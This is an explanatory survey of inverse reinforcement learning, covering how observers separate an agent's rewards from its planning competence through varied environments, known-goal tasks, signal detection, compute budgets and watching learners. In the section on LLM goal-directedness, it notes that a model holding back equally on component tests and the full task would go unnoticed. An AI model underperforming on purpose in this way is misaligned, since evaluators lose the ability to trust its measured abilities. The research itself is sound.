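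Suppose the two-state agent has a discount factor of 0.5, and its actions stop mattering after the last step. On that step it behaves as if its discount factor were 0, staying 73.1% of the time in state 1 and 50% in state 2. On the step before, it looks one step ahead and stays 78.8% of the time in state 1 and 42.3% in state 2. The same calculation as before recovers all the differences in reward. But the observer needs many runs that reach the last step, because each run has only one.

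The method also requires that the agent be able to reach every state after the same number of steps, and that its possible action sequences divide its time among the states in enough different ways.

### Variables the agent cannot influence

An observer can't identify some goals, no matter how many environments it watches the agent in. Suppose an agent gets an extra reward of 5 on every rainy day, whatever it does, and can't affect the weather. The bonus adds the same amount to the value of every action, even in an environment with a different climate. It therefore never changes the agent's choices, so the observer can't find out whether the agent likes rain.

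Rolland and colleagues prove this for any state variable whose next value depends only on its own previous value. Such variables, including customer demand and stock market movements, are common in economics. In an investment model with 400 states, a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies independently of its decisions. Two environments with different amounts of variation gave a rank of 552, short of the required 799.

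An observer who only wants to predict an agent's choices may not need enough information to identify its rewards. Rolland and colleagues found that observing four experts on a windy grid, each facing a different distribution of winds, was not enough to identify the rewards. The rewards they inferred still led to the right policy under other wind distributions. But an observer who could change the wind, or who wanted to know how well the agent's life was going, would need to know whether the agent likes wind for its own sake.

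Restricting the possible goals can also help. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, remaining capital and investment, which made the three weights exactly identifiable. This assumption rules out a firm that values high productivity for its own sake. That is reasonable for a firm, but the data did not establish it.

### Small differences and estimated transitions

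The rank condition shows whether perfect data would suffice, but not how accurate real data must be. In the two-state example, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the probabilities of staying by only about 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points. The rank is still 3, but the observer must divide by the difference between the discount factors, 0.01. An error of 0.01 in the log-odds of staying in state 1 can then shift the inferred difference between the two states' values by about 0.6, when the true difference is 0.7. Cao and colleagues warn that in practice the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data don't cause large errors in the solution.

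Errors in the transition probabilities can also lead an observer to conclude that the data identify a reward when they don't. When the probabilities are estimated from a limited sample, the weather will usually seem to depend slightly on the agent's actions, so the estimated matrix may have full rank even though the true one does not. Rolland and colleagues give a safer test, based on the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how close the equations come to leaving an ambiguity besides the constant. To pass the test with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this value must be more than about 2.5 times the largest error in the estimated transition matrices. Halving that error takes roughly four times as many samples.

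### Choosing the environments

The results so far take the environments as given, but Amin and Singh let an experimenter choose them. They show that by choosing a series of environments well, the experimenter can identify the rewards of an agent that always acts optimally. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the experimenter sees the agent's whole policy in each environment.

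If the experimenter can set the transition probabilities freely, the procedure starts with a knockout tournament to find the agent's best state. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to remain in forever. A single environment can contain all these pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best otherwise. The experimenter raises α if the agent takes the gamble and lowers α if the agent stays. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's position on a scale from worst to best.

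The experimenter can run the gambles for all states at once and halve the uncertainty with each environment. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, seven environments are enough to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles. The total grows only logarithmically with the number of states divided by the precision.

Few experimenters have such power, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x may also like a square y along the way. The experimenter can learn how much it likes y by moving the walls so that x is far away and y is near. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best of many methods that used a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. Amin and Singh propose choosing each new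 maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

Later work deals with more realistic limits. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapts the environments to what the observer has already learned. In experiments, the resulting rewards transferred better than those learned from randomly chosen environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a fixed set of available environments and gives the first guarantees on how many demonstrations an observer needs when choosing among them. The choice matters because some environments reveal more than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where a reward learned in the first also works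 in the second, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback.

Another agent's policy can also serve as the environment. Suppose poachers choose between two sites, and rangers patrol the northern one half the time. An observer can learn only the northern site's average appeal from the poachers' choices. An average of 2 could mean that the site is worth 4 without rangers and 0 with them, or 2 in either case. If the rangers patrol it all the time, its appeal falls to 0 in the first case and stays at 2 in the second. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that in some games a leader who never varies its policy can't learn enough about a softmax opponent to choose well, however long it watches. They also give a method for choosing informative policies. With this method, the leader's remaining loss is roughly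 inversely proportional to the square root of the number of encounters, so halving it takes about four times as many.

### What more environments cannot separate

Throughout, the observer has known the sharpness. Multiplying the formula for R by β shows what happens otherwise:

β × R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + β × V(s) − γ × E[β × V(s′)]

R and V now appear only multiplied by β, so the three pairs from the fork all fit the four probabilities in the two-state example. This includes the pair (−1, −1), in which the agent dislikes staying in state 1. All three pairs also predict the same behaviour in every other environment, so adding environments never removes the sign flip. Van der Laan and colleagues fix the sharpness at 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

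A second environment can show whether the sharpness has changed. In the example, the future affects the two log-odds of staying by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum is always β times the same total reward difference. If the sum doubled from 1 to 2 and the goal had stayed the same, the observer could conclude that the sharpness had doubled. The observer has to assume the goal is unchanged because a different goal could also double the sum, and the equation used for this inference can no longer serve as a check.

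Observing an agent in more environments also cannot show whether its less frequent choices are mistakes. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the economists' and machine-learning versions of the softmax model produce the same policy for any transition probabilities and any discount factor below 1.

A slightly different planner can pass the check and still mislead the observer. Suppose the two-state agent chooses by the softmax rule but plans as if all its later choices will be perfect. At a discount factor of 0.5, it chooses to stay 81.8% of the time in state 1 and 37.8% in state 2. At a discount factor of 0, the figures are 73.1% and 50%, as before. The two log-odds still shift by equal and opposite amounts, here 0.5. But an observer who applies the usual formula finds that staying in state 1 is worth 1.27 more than staying in state 2, when the true difference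 is 1, and so mistakes the agent's overconfidence about its later choices for a stronger preference for state 1.

A third environment could expose this error. Under the inferred rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would stay 87.8% and 27.4% of the time, but it stays 87.0% and 28.9% of the time. The observer would need a few thousand visits to state 2 to be confident of such a small gap. Rolland and colleagues show that their results also hold for a wider family of random choice rules, as long as the observer knows which rule the agent follows. They leave open whether the wider family describes real people better.

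The agent must also know that the environment has changed. A student who hasn't heard that the journal closed will keep writing, and will look like one who enjoys writing for its own sake. The observer can tell the student and see whether the writing continues. It is harder when the student keeps a false belief despite being told, such as an overoptimistic view of how fast the work will go.

### Requiring the same planner everywhere

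Requiring only that the planner be the same in every environment, without specifying what it is, is not enough to identify the agent's reward function. A planner in Shah and colleagues' sense can respond to the environment, so it could be a list that gives the probabilities 0.731 and 0.5 for a discount factor of 0, and 0.794 and 0.414 for a discount factor of 0.5, whatever the rewards are. This single planner fits both environments with any reward function. Observing a third environment would not help, because its probabilities could be added to the list.

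The requirement rules out more if the planner can't see the environment. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner looks only at immediate rewards, so with a fixed reward function it must behave the same way everywhere. Suppose each visit to state 1 comes with a number from 1 to 100 that determines what the agent does. On visits numbered 74 to 79, the agent switches when its discount factor is 0 and stays when it is 0.5. No single reward function can make the greedy planner do both. The same observation rules out an agent that follows one fixed habit regardless of the consequences. Watching several environments, unlike watching one, can therefore show that behaviour responds to its consequences.

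This still doesn't show what the agent wants. An indifferent planner that sees the environment can simulate what a sensible agent would do there and do the same, whatever its own reward function is. It will respond to every change as the sensible agent would, including changes nobody has tried yet, so correctly predicting the agent's behavior in new environments can't rule out such a planner.

The theorems of Cao et al. and Rolland et al. work because they assume much more than a constant planner. They specify how the agent's choices depend on its rewards and on the consequences of its actions, including the direction of that dependence. An observer could try to learn this dependence from tasks where the agent's goal is known, but would then have to assume that the agent plans the same way when its goal is unknown.

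## Measuring competence where the goal is known

An observer who can't tell what an agent wants on one task may know what it wants on another. Chess players usually want to win, and paid subjects in an experiment usually want the larger payment. On such tasks the observer already knows the reward function, so they can use the agent's behaviour to infer its planner, which is how it turns goals into actions. The observer can then assume the agent uses the same planner on other tasks and infer its goals there.

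The agent at the fork goes left 73% of the time, so the log-odds of going left, which equal its sharpness times its reward difference, are 1. Suppose the observer takes the agent to a second fork, where the right branch is known to be worth 1 more to the agent, and it goes right 88% of the time. The log-odds are now 2, so its sharpness is 2. If the agent is equally sharp at the first fork, its reward difference there is 0.5. If it had taken the better branch at the second fork only 27% of the time, its sharpness would have been −1, and the observer would have concluded that it prefers the right branch at the first fork. A single task with a known goal can therefore reveal a sign flip, which no number of extra environments could do.

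This inference assumes that the agent's sharpness is the same at both forks. An agent that concentrates harder when food is at stake might have a sharpness of 2 at the second fork and 1 at the first. The observer would then infer half its true preference, and the inferred preference and sharpness would still predict 73% exactly. More forks with known rewards would show how much the sharpness varies among them, but not whether the first fork resembles them. Shah and colleagues assume that the agent plans "in the same way for sufficiently similar environments". They call this assumption strong because people may have rules of thumb, and therefore biases, specific to each kind of task.

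The observer also has to be right about the goal they treat as known. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give this as a reason for studying simulated people instead of real ones. To check an inferred reward function against a real person's, experimenters would first have to learn the person's actual reward function from what they do or report, using some theory of their biases. If that theory were wrong, the check would not reveal the error.

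### A test on simulated agents

Shah and colleagues also used simulated agents, whose true rewards they could look up. The agents moved around random 14-by-14 grids that contained walls and seven squares with rewards or penalties, and any move could slip sideways. One agent planned optimally and five had biases:

- A myopic agent saw only nearby rewards.
- An overconfident agent underestimated the risk of slipping.
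- An underconfident agent overestimated that risk.
- A naive hyperbolic discounter, which gave too much weight to immediate rewards, set out for a large reward and gave in to a smaller one on the way.
- A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter foresaw the temptation and took a longer route around it.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose by the softmax rule, which made 12 agents in all.

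Shah and colleagues represented the planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. If the rewards are known, a program can adjust the network until its policies match the agent's. Once the network is fixed, the program can instead adjust the rewards until the policies match. The dataset had 8,000 demonstrations, each a policy on one grid. The known-goal method used 7,000 of them to learn the planner and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000.

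A second method had no known rewards but assumed the agent was close to optimal. It trained the network on 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the agent being studied. Two other methods trained the network on optimal or softmax agents, then kept it fixed. The last method learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch.

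Shah and colleagues scored each method by giving its inferred rewards to an optimal planner and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the planner collected.

| Method | Average share of attainable reward |
|---|---|
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner started near optimal, then learned together with the rewards | 86.4% |
| Planner assumed to be softmax | 79.7% |
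| Planner assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6% |

The method that started from scratch predicted behaviour best, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, so choosing a method by predictive accuracy would have meant picking one that failed to infer the agents' goals. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted between 62% and 73% of an agent's actions correctly and beat the other methods for every one of the 12 agents. The other four methods in the table scored between 54% and 64%. When the optimal planner used the rewards inferred from scratch, it scored the same 2.6% for every agent, which suggests that those rewards had little to do with what each agent wanted. A variant that adjusted the planner and the rewards in turn did even worse, at −3.9%, which means its rewards led the optimal planner to collect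 more penalties than rewards.

Known rewards and a near-optimal start each did better on six of the 12 agents. Known rewards helped most with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, scoring about 99% on both, against 76% and 77% for the near-optimal start. For the noisy overconfident agent, the near-optimal start scored 86% and known rewards 79%. Shah and colleagues think the near-optimal start sometimes did better because most of their agents were close to optimal, which the method with known rewards had to learn from the data.

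The neural network was a source of error. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, they recovered 98.1% of the attainable reward for the optimal agent, compared with 86.9% for the known-goal method and 88.5% for the near-optimal start. They concluded that the loss from using the network outweighed the benefit of learning biases. However, the exact calculation recovered only 8.7% for the noisy version of the same agent, so exact planning helped little when the model of the agent's choices was wrong.

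### What a correct model of a bias is worth

Chan and colleagues removed the approximation to find out how much an observer could learn with a correct model. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including noisy choice, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. In 20 small random environments, an observer who knew the type and degree of the irrationality calculated the exact probability of each of 64 possible reward functions.

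Unexpectedly, with enough behaviour to observe, agents with seven of the eight irrationalities revealed more about their goals than perfectly rational agents did, at least at some strengths of the irrationality. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

A rational agent can have the same best plan under many different goals, so watching it carry out the plan doesn't show which of those goals it has. A biased agent may respond to differences that the rational one ignores. In one example, a grid has a large reward and a small one on either side of a hole. A rational agent always goes for the large reward, but a short-sighted agent takes the small one if it is worth anything, so its choice shows whether the small reward has any value to it.

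The effect also appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way under all four. One who planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough. Identifying which of the four reward functions a driver has takes two bits of information. The short-sighted driver's behaviour supplied about one bit, and the far-sighted driver's supplied less than a hundredth of a bit.

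An observer gets the extra information only by modeling the bias correctly, which is a reason to measure biases where the goal is known. The model doesn't have to be perfect. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed softmax choice. Assuming softmax choice could be worse than making no inference at all.

### Knowing the reward of one action

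Economists often don't know the whole reward function for any task. They may instead assume, as we did for the two-state agent, that they know the reward for one action in each state, which they call an anchor action. On the grid of 100 squares, where the policy supplied 100 numbers too few, an anchor in every square supplies the missing 100. Rawat and Rust describe how an observer then works out the other rewards. The anchor's reward and the probability of choosing it determine its total value. The log-odds then give the total values of the other actions, and subtracting the expected future value from each leaves its immediate reward.

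In one example, people read fiction online in episodes and can always stop for good. The researchers set the reward for stopping to 0, which lets them separate how much a reader enjoys the present episode from how much the reader looks forward to later ones.

Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can mispredict behaviour in new circumstances. Suppose a reader with a sharpness of 1 and a discount factor of 0.5 gets 0 from reading each episode and a one-off relief worth 1 from stopping. This reader continues reading 45% of the time. A researcher who assumes that stopping is worth 0 will infer that reading each episode is worth −0.5, which also predicts 45%. Then the publisher announces that the next episode will be the last, so nothing follows either choice. The reader now continues 27% of the time, but the researcher predicts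 38%.

The error shows up only because the environment changed. An anchor removes potential shaping, but the observer can't use it to measure competence, because the calculation assumes the softmax rule and its sharpness. The observer can test the planner itself with a task whose goal is fully known.

### What a known goal reveals about beliefs

When the whole goal is known, the observer can try to find out why an agent falls short of it. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) does this for professional servers, assuming that a server wants to win the service game, the series of points in which the same player serves. On each serve, a server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. If servers mix these directions as game theory recommends, each direction gives the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise a server would gain by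 using the best one more often.

In ten pairings of leading male tennis players, the server's estimated chance of winning differed between serve directions. Choosing the best direction at every stage would have raised Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 92%, and Federer's chance against Djokovic from 82% to 88%. These figures assume that the receiver does not adapt, but a good receiver eventually would.

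A server might choose badly despite knowing the odds, or choose well given false beliefs about them. To separate these explanations, Anderson and colleagues fitted models of servers who choose almost optimally given their beliefs about each kind of serve. The models allowed for some random error in the choices, but the estimated error was small, so Anderson and colleagues concluded that the main problem was false beliefs rather than an inability to optimise. In the model of a server who plans for the whole game, these beliefs were usually too pessimistic. For example, the beliefs that would explain Murray's serves against Djokovic implied that he would win 58% of his service games, but he actually won 72%. A model of a server who thinks only about the current point usually fitted better.

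That conclusion depends partly on the models, which allow for few systematic errors other than a false belief or a short planning horizon. The evidence that servers fall short at all is also disputed. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, studied nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit the theory very closely. Anderson and colleagues say much of the disagreement arises because they allow a serve's success to depend on the directions of earlier serves. Without that dependence, they found unequal chances of winning a point in only two of the ten pairings.

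The goal may also be less simple than it looks. A player who is saving energy for a later game, or who enjoys hitting aces, would look like one with mistaken beliefs. Players can also choose a good target and miss it. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) adds information about such misses by comparing where college players say they aim with their actual serves and with the best place to aim.

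### Separating skill from the weighing of errors

An observer often knows part of the goal. A doctor who reads scans presumably wants to be right, but may consider a missed illness worse than a false alarm. If records show which patients were ill, the observer can measure both the doctor's skill and how much weight the doctor gives each kind of error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, provides a simple method.

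Suppose three doctors read scans from a group in which half the patients are ill. A doctor's hit rate is the share of ill patients the doctor calls ill, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy patients the doctor calls ill.

| Doctor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Skill | Calls a patient ill if the probability of illness is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2 | 50% |
| B | 0.93 | 0.31 | 2 | 27% |
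| C | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1 | 50% |

The theory assumes that each scan makes an impression on the doctor. The strength of these impressions is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both healthy and ill patients, but the average is higher for ill patients. Skill is the distance between the two averages. Doctor A calls 16% of healthy patients ill, so A's cut-off for calling a patient ill is 1 standard deviation above the healthy average. A also calls 84% of ill patients ill, so the cut-off is 1 below the ill average, and the averages are 2 apart. For B the distances are 0.5 and 1.5, which also add up to 2. For C they are 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1.

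The last column gives the probability of illness at each doctor's cut-off. At A's and C's cut-offs, an impression is equally likely to come from an ill or a healthy patient. At B's, it is 0.37 times as likely to come from an ill patient as from a healthy one, so B calls patients ill when the probability of illness is at least 0.37 / 1.37, or 27%. If the doctors minimise the expected harm from their errors, B considers a miss 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, times as bad as a false alarm, while A and C consider the two errors equally bad.

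So A and B are equally skilled but weigh errors differently, while A and C differ only in skill. The decisions alone would not show the difference in skill, because A and C both call half of the patients ill.

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) calculate how many decisions an observer needs to see. In their main example, an emergency room doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The observer knows each patient's probability of having one, given the information available, and looks for the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to find this threshold to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

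If every case is clear, however, an observer can't identify the threshold even with unlimited data. Any doctor who prefers being right will treat the patients who are certainly having a heart attack and no one else, regardless of how the doctor weighs the two errors. The observer can infer that weighting only if some cases are uncertain.

The method can also work for some doctors who reason poorly. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but uses them as well as possible. An observer who knows this can recalculate each patient's probability from those two measurements, and needs no more decisions than before. An observer who doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses may have to infer them. This inference requires an extra technical condition, and the number of decisions needed grows with the square of the desired precision. Assuming only that the doctor's decisions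 are close to the best possible is not enough, even with unlimited data.

Both methods assume that the doctor wants to diagnose correctly. A doctor with a hit rate of 0.16 and a false-alarm rate of 0.84 can clearly tell ill patients from healthy ones, but the numbers don't show whether the doctor is confused about the labels or wants to do harm.

### Mistaking skill or beliefs for priorities

If doctors differed only in how they weighed missed cases against false diagnoses, those who diagnosed an illness more often would miss fewer cases of it. When doctors also differ in skill, those who diagnose it more often can also miss more cases.

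Suppose, for example, that the three doctors in the table keep the same hit and false-alarm rates in a group where only one patient in ten is ill. A then calls 23% of patients ill and misses 16% of the ill ones. B calls 37% ill and misses 7%, as you would expect of a doctor who worries more about misses. C calls 35% ill and still misses 31%, because C is less skilled.

Skill can also affect how many diagnoses a doctor makes. In the example where half the patients are ill, a doctor with C's skill who weighed errors as B does would have a hit rate of 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of 0.69. Someone who looked only at the number of diagnoses would think this doctor far more cautious than B, even though both weigh errors the same way.

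It is harder to tell whether an agent has false beliefs or just weighs errors differently. Laidlaw and Russell suggest comparing the level of risk at which a doctor acts for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance. A higher threshold for the uninsured would mean that the doctor gives less weight to missing their heart attacks. But this assumes that the doctor judges the risks correctly, and a doctor who underestimates the risk for uninsured patients would make the same decisions.

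Varying the options an agent chooses from can help an observer separate its goals from its competence. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, describes an employer who hires more often from one of two groups, although members of both succeed at the job half the time. The employer may wrongly believe that the favoured group is more capable, or may prefer its members. Duraj gives conditions under which an observer can identify false beliefs from recorded outcomes and the employer's choices among varied sets of options. One condition is that the employer's private information does not depend on which options are available.

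Without such data, assumptions about what people know can determine what they seem to want. In *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, Gualdani and Sinha (2020) studied voters in the 2017 British general election without assuming how much the voters knew about the parties and candidates. As a result, they could generally narrow the voters' preferences only to a range that fitted the votes. Several conclusions that followed from treating voters as fully informed or fully uninformed no longer clearly held.

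### Skills that an agent does not use

Measured skill reflects what an agent did, which may be less than it could have done. If doctor A tossed a coin for 44% of the scans and read the rest properly, A's hit and false-alarm rates would be 0.69 and 0.31, the same as C's. A would look less skilled in the records, even though A was not trying on some of the scans.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, look for this kind of gap in AI systems. They first test a model on the separate skills that a larger task requires and calculate how well it would do if it used them fully. Then they give it the larger task. Their measure, which they call goal-directedness, is

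(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its skills − random score)

A value of 1 means the model uses its skills fully, even if it is bad at the task. A value of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives a slightly different reading each time. Suppose there are three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 cm high. The best tower is 18 cm, and a random pair averages 16 cm. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate a block's height, and it can take unlimited measurements. If its errors in that test would lead to towers averaging 17.8 cm, but the towers it builds average 17.2 cm, its goal-directedness is (17.2 − 16) / (17.8 − 16), or about 0.67.

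Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their skills, particularly in tasks that required gathering information. For example, they often took too few measurements when they had to estimate heights as only one step in building something. The two best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored close to 1, which represents full use of their skills. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little.

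A model may score low because it lacks a skill, even if it is motivated to do the task. Combining several skills may itself be a skill, and a model could lack it while having all the others. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns more generally that consistent failure may reflect limited capabilities instead of a missing goal. It therefore combines capability tests with changes to the environment that keep the task equally difficult, and the agent it studies handles those changes well.

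A score above 1 means that the separate tests underestimated the model's skills, perhaps because it did not try hard enough on them. But a model that held back equally in the separate tests and the larger task could still score 1, so the error would go unnoticed.

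## Varying time, compute and skill

A chess player with ten minutes for a move usually plays better than the same player with ten seconds. An observer who did not know that chess players want to win could infer this by giving them more time and seeing that they won more often. The observer would have to assume that extra thinking serves the player's goal, but would not need a task with a known goal or a formula for how players choose their moves.

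Suppose the agent at the fork goes left 73% of the time when it has one second to decide and 88% when it has ten. Then left must be at least as good for it as right, because otherwise the extra time would have made its choices worse. If the percentages were reversed, the observer would conclude that right is at least as good as left, even though the agent usually goes left in both cases. Perhaps the agent goes left out of habit, and thinking partly overcomes the habit.

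### What steady improvement rules out

If planners are unrestricted, every goal still fits the observations, because each budget could have its own planner that returns the observed 73% or 88% whatever the rewards are.

The assumption that removes most of these planners is that, for a fixed reward function, the value of the agent's behaviour never falls as its budget grows. For a choice among several outcomes, each increase in the budget then gives one linear inequality:

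Σ (new frequency − old frequency) × R(outcome) ≥ 0

In a longer task, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state replaces the frequencies.

Suppose an agent chooses among outcomes A, B and C at three budgets. The last two columns of the table give the average reward under two possible reward functions.

| Budget | A | B | C | Value if A = 2, B = 1, C = 0 | Value if A = 0.6, B = 1, C = 0 |
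|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.64 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.66 |
| Large | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.60 | 0.76 |

1. From the small budget to the medium one, 0.2 × R(A) − 0.1 × R(B) − 0.1 × R(C) ≥ 0, so A is worth at least the average of B and C.
2. From the medium budget to the large one, 0.1 × R(B) − 0.1 × R(C) ≥ 0, so B is worth at least as much as C.

A is therefore also worth at least as much as C. The observer can't tell whether A or B is better, because the value rises at every step under both reward functions in the table, but the two functions rank A and B differently.

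A softmax agent whose sharpness rises with its budget always satisfies the assumption, but it could not have produced these frequencies. If it chose A and B equally often at the small budget, it must value them equally, so it would choose them equally often at every budget. The assumption therefore allows many planners that the softmax rule excludes.

Reversing the sign of every reward turns each rise in value into a fall, so a single strict improvement rules out the sign flip. But the frequencies don't show that any improvement was strict, because a reward of zero for everything satisfies all the inequalities. The observer must also assume that the agent cares about the outcome and that thinking helped at least once. The ambiguity from potential shaping remains, and removing it still requires a change of environment.

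Observing the agent at more budgets can expose a false assumption that more thinking never makes its choices worse. Suppose that at a fourth, larger budget the frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The new inequality implies that C is worth at least the average of A and B. Since C is worth no more than either of them, all three must be worth the same. Either the agent is indifferent or more thinking has made its choices worse. But if more thinking made them worse at every step, the inequalities would be consistent with each other and the observer would infer the opposite of the agent's goal.

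With 100 choices at each budget, the rise in B's share of choices from 0.3 to 0.4 is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the observer couldn't yet be confident that B is at least as good as C.

### Inferring the budget along with the goal

Often nobody records how much an agent thought. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer this computation budget and the agent's goal together. They describe an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. In a second maze, the best route to the orange star is the same length but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. A softmax model of the kind they criticise predicts the same choice in both mazes, because it depends only on how good each route is. An agent that can look only a few moves ahead would behave differently in the two mazes.

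The observer chooses a search procedure that can stop after any number of steps and still return an answer, such as looking one more move ahead each time. The budget, b, is the number of steps. For a given reward function, the probability of an action is

P(action | R) = Σ P(b) × P(action | R, b)

The sum is over budgets, and a program adjusts the rewards and the probabilities of the budgets to make the observed actions as likely as possible. The calculation stays manageable because one run of the search up to the largest budget also gives the answers for all the smaller ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer faced a similar sum over all possible planners. Here the only planners are a single search procedure stopped at different points. Because that procedure looks for high rewards, the sign flip is ruled out before the observer sees any data.

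Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits. It recovered these planning depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to inaccuracies in the rewards inferred for the exits. The method therefore recovered competence better than goals, even though the agents followed exactly the model the observer assumed.

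The next test used nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. A speaker who thinks about the listener might call a purplish colour "blue" because another of the three is more obviously purple. The budget was the number of steps of such reasoning. Jacob and colleagues found that the weakest pairs of players described colours literally, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about each other. The speaker's immediate goal was to convey the target colour, and modelling the budget barely helped to identify that colour. The models that inferred budgets guessed the target 82.7% or 84.0% of the time, depending on how they grouped the games, compared with 83.3% for a purely literal model.

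In chess, the budget was the number of positions a simulated player examined. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game, as expected if they measured thinking. But everyone in the data was presumably trying to win, and Jacob and colleagues learned the value of positions from a separate set of games before they fitted the budgets. The chess results therefore support the budget as a measure of competence, but they do not test whether the method can separate competence from an unknown goal.

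### Watching an agent learn

Practice can also improve an agent's behaviour. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watching his Japanese friend Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. They ask whether Bob could work out what the game rewards by seeing how Alice's play changes, and then beat both her and her grandfather.

Their learner improves by a softened version of policy iteration, a standard method that alternates, as Rawat and Rust explain, between calculating the value of a policy and improving it. The learner works out the value of each action on the assumption that it will carry on with its old policy π₁ afterwards. Its new policy π₂ follows the softmax rule for those values. Jacq and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward function up to potential shaping from these two policies alone:

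R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π₂(a | s) + (γ/β) × E[D(s′)]

D(s′) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the old and new policies differ in the next state. The formula works because log π₂ gives the learner's action values up to a constant for each state. The observer knows the old policy, so they can subtract the value of continuing with it, which leaves the immediate reward.

Suppose the two-state agent, with a sharpness of 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, starts by staying half the time in each state. After one improvement, it stays 77.7% of the time in state 1 and 43.8% in state 2. The formula gives a shaped version of its true rewards. An observer who thought the agent had finished learning and assumed that switching was worth 0 would infer rewards of 0.94 for staying in state 1 and 0.06 for staying in state 2. The true rewards are 1 and 0.

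The theorem requires two exact policies, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the sharpness. Jacq and colleagues also tested the method with less information, on a small grid where the observer saw 1,000 moves after each improvement and assumed a sharpness less than half the true value. An agent trained on the inferred rewards still outscored three of the four kinds of learner, including one that improved by random amounts. It scored slightly below the fourth.

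In tests with simulated robots, agents trained on the inferred rewards beat the learner's last observed performance on three of four tasks. On the fourth, a one-legged hopper, the agent did worse than the learner had at the start. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the hopper fell over so often early in its training that the method assigned reward to falling. If so, the method treated a lack of skill as a goal, which it was designed to avoid.

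Later methods make different assumptions about how the agent learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) infers the reward function from a series of changes to the numbers that define the learner's policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the learner takes small steps in the direction that seems to increase its reward, and that the observer knows the size of those steps. These assumptions may be reasonable for a program with a known learning rule, but nobody knows Alice's learning rule.

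Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what the observer can learn without knowing the rule. They assume only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average loss per step, relative to the best fixed policy, shrinks towards zero. This is weaker than assuming steady improvement, because the learner may get worse for a while. When the learner repeatedly chooses among actions, the observer can guess that the learner's latest action is the best one and will lose at most slightly more in total than the learner does.

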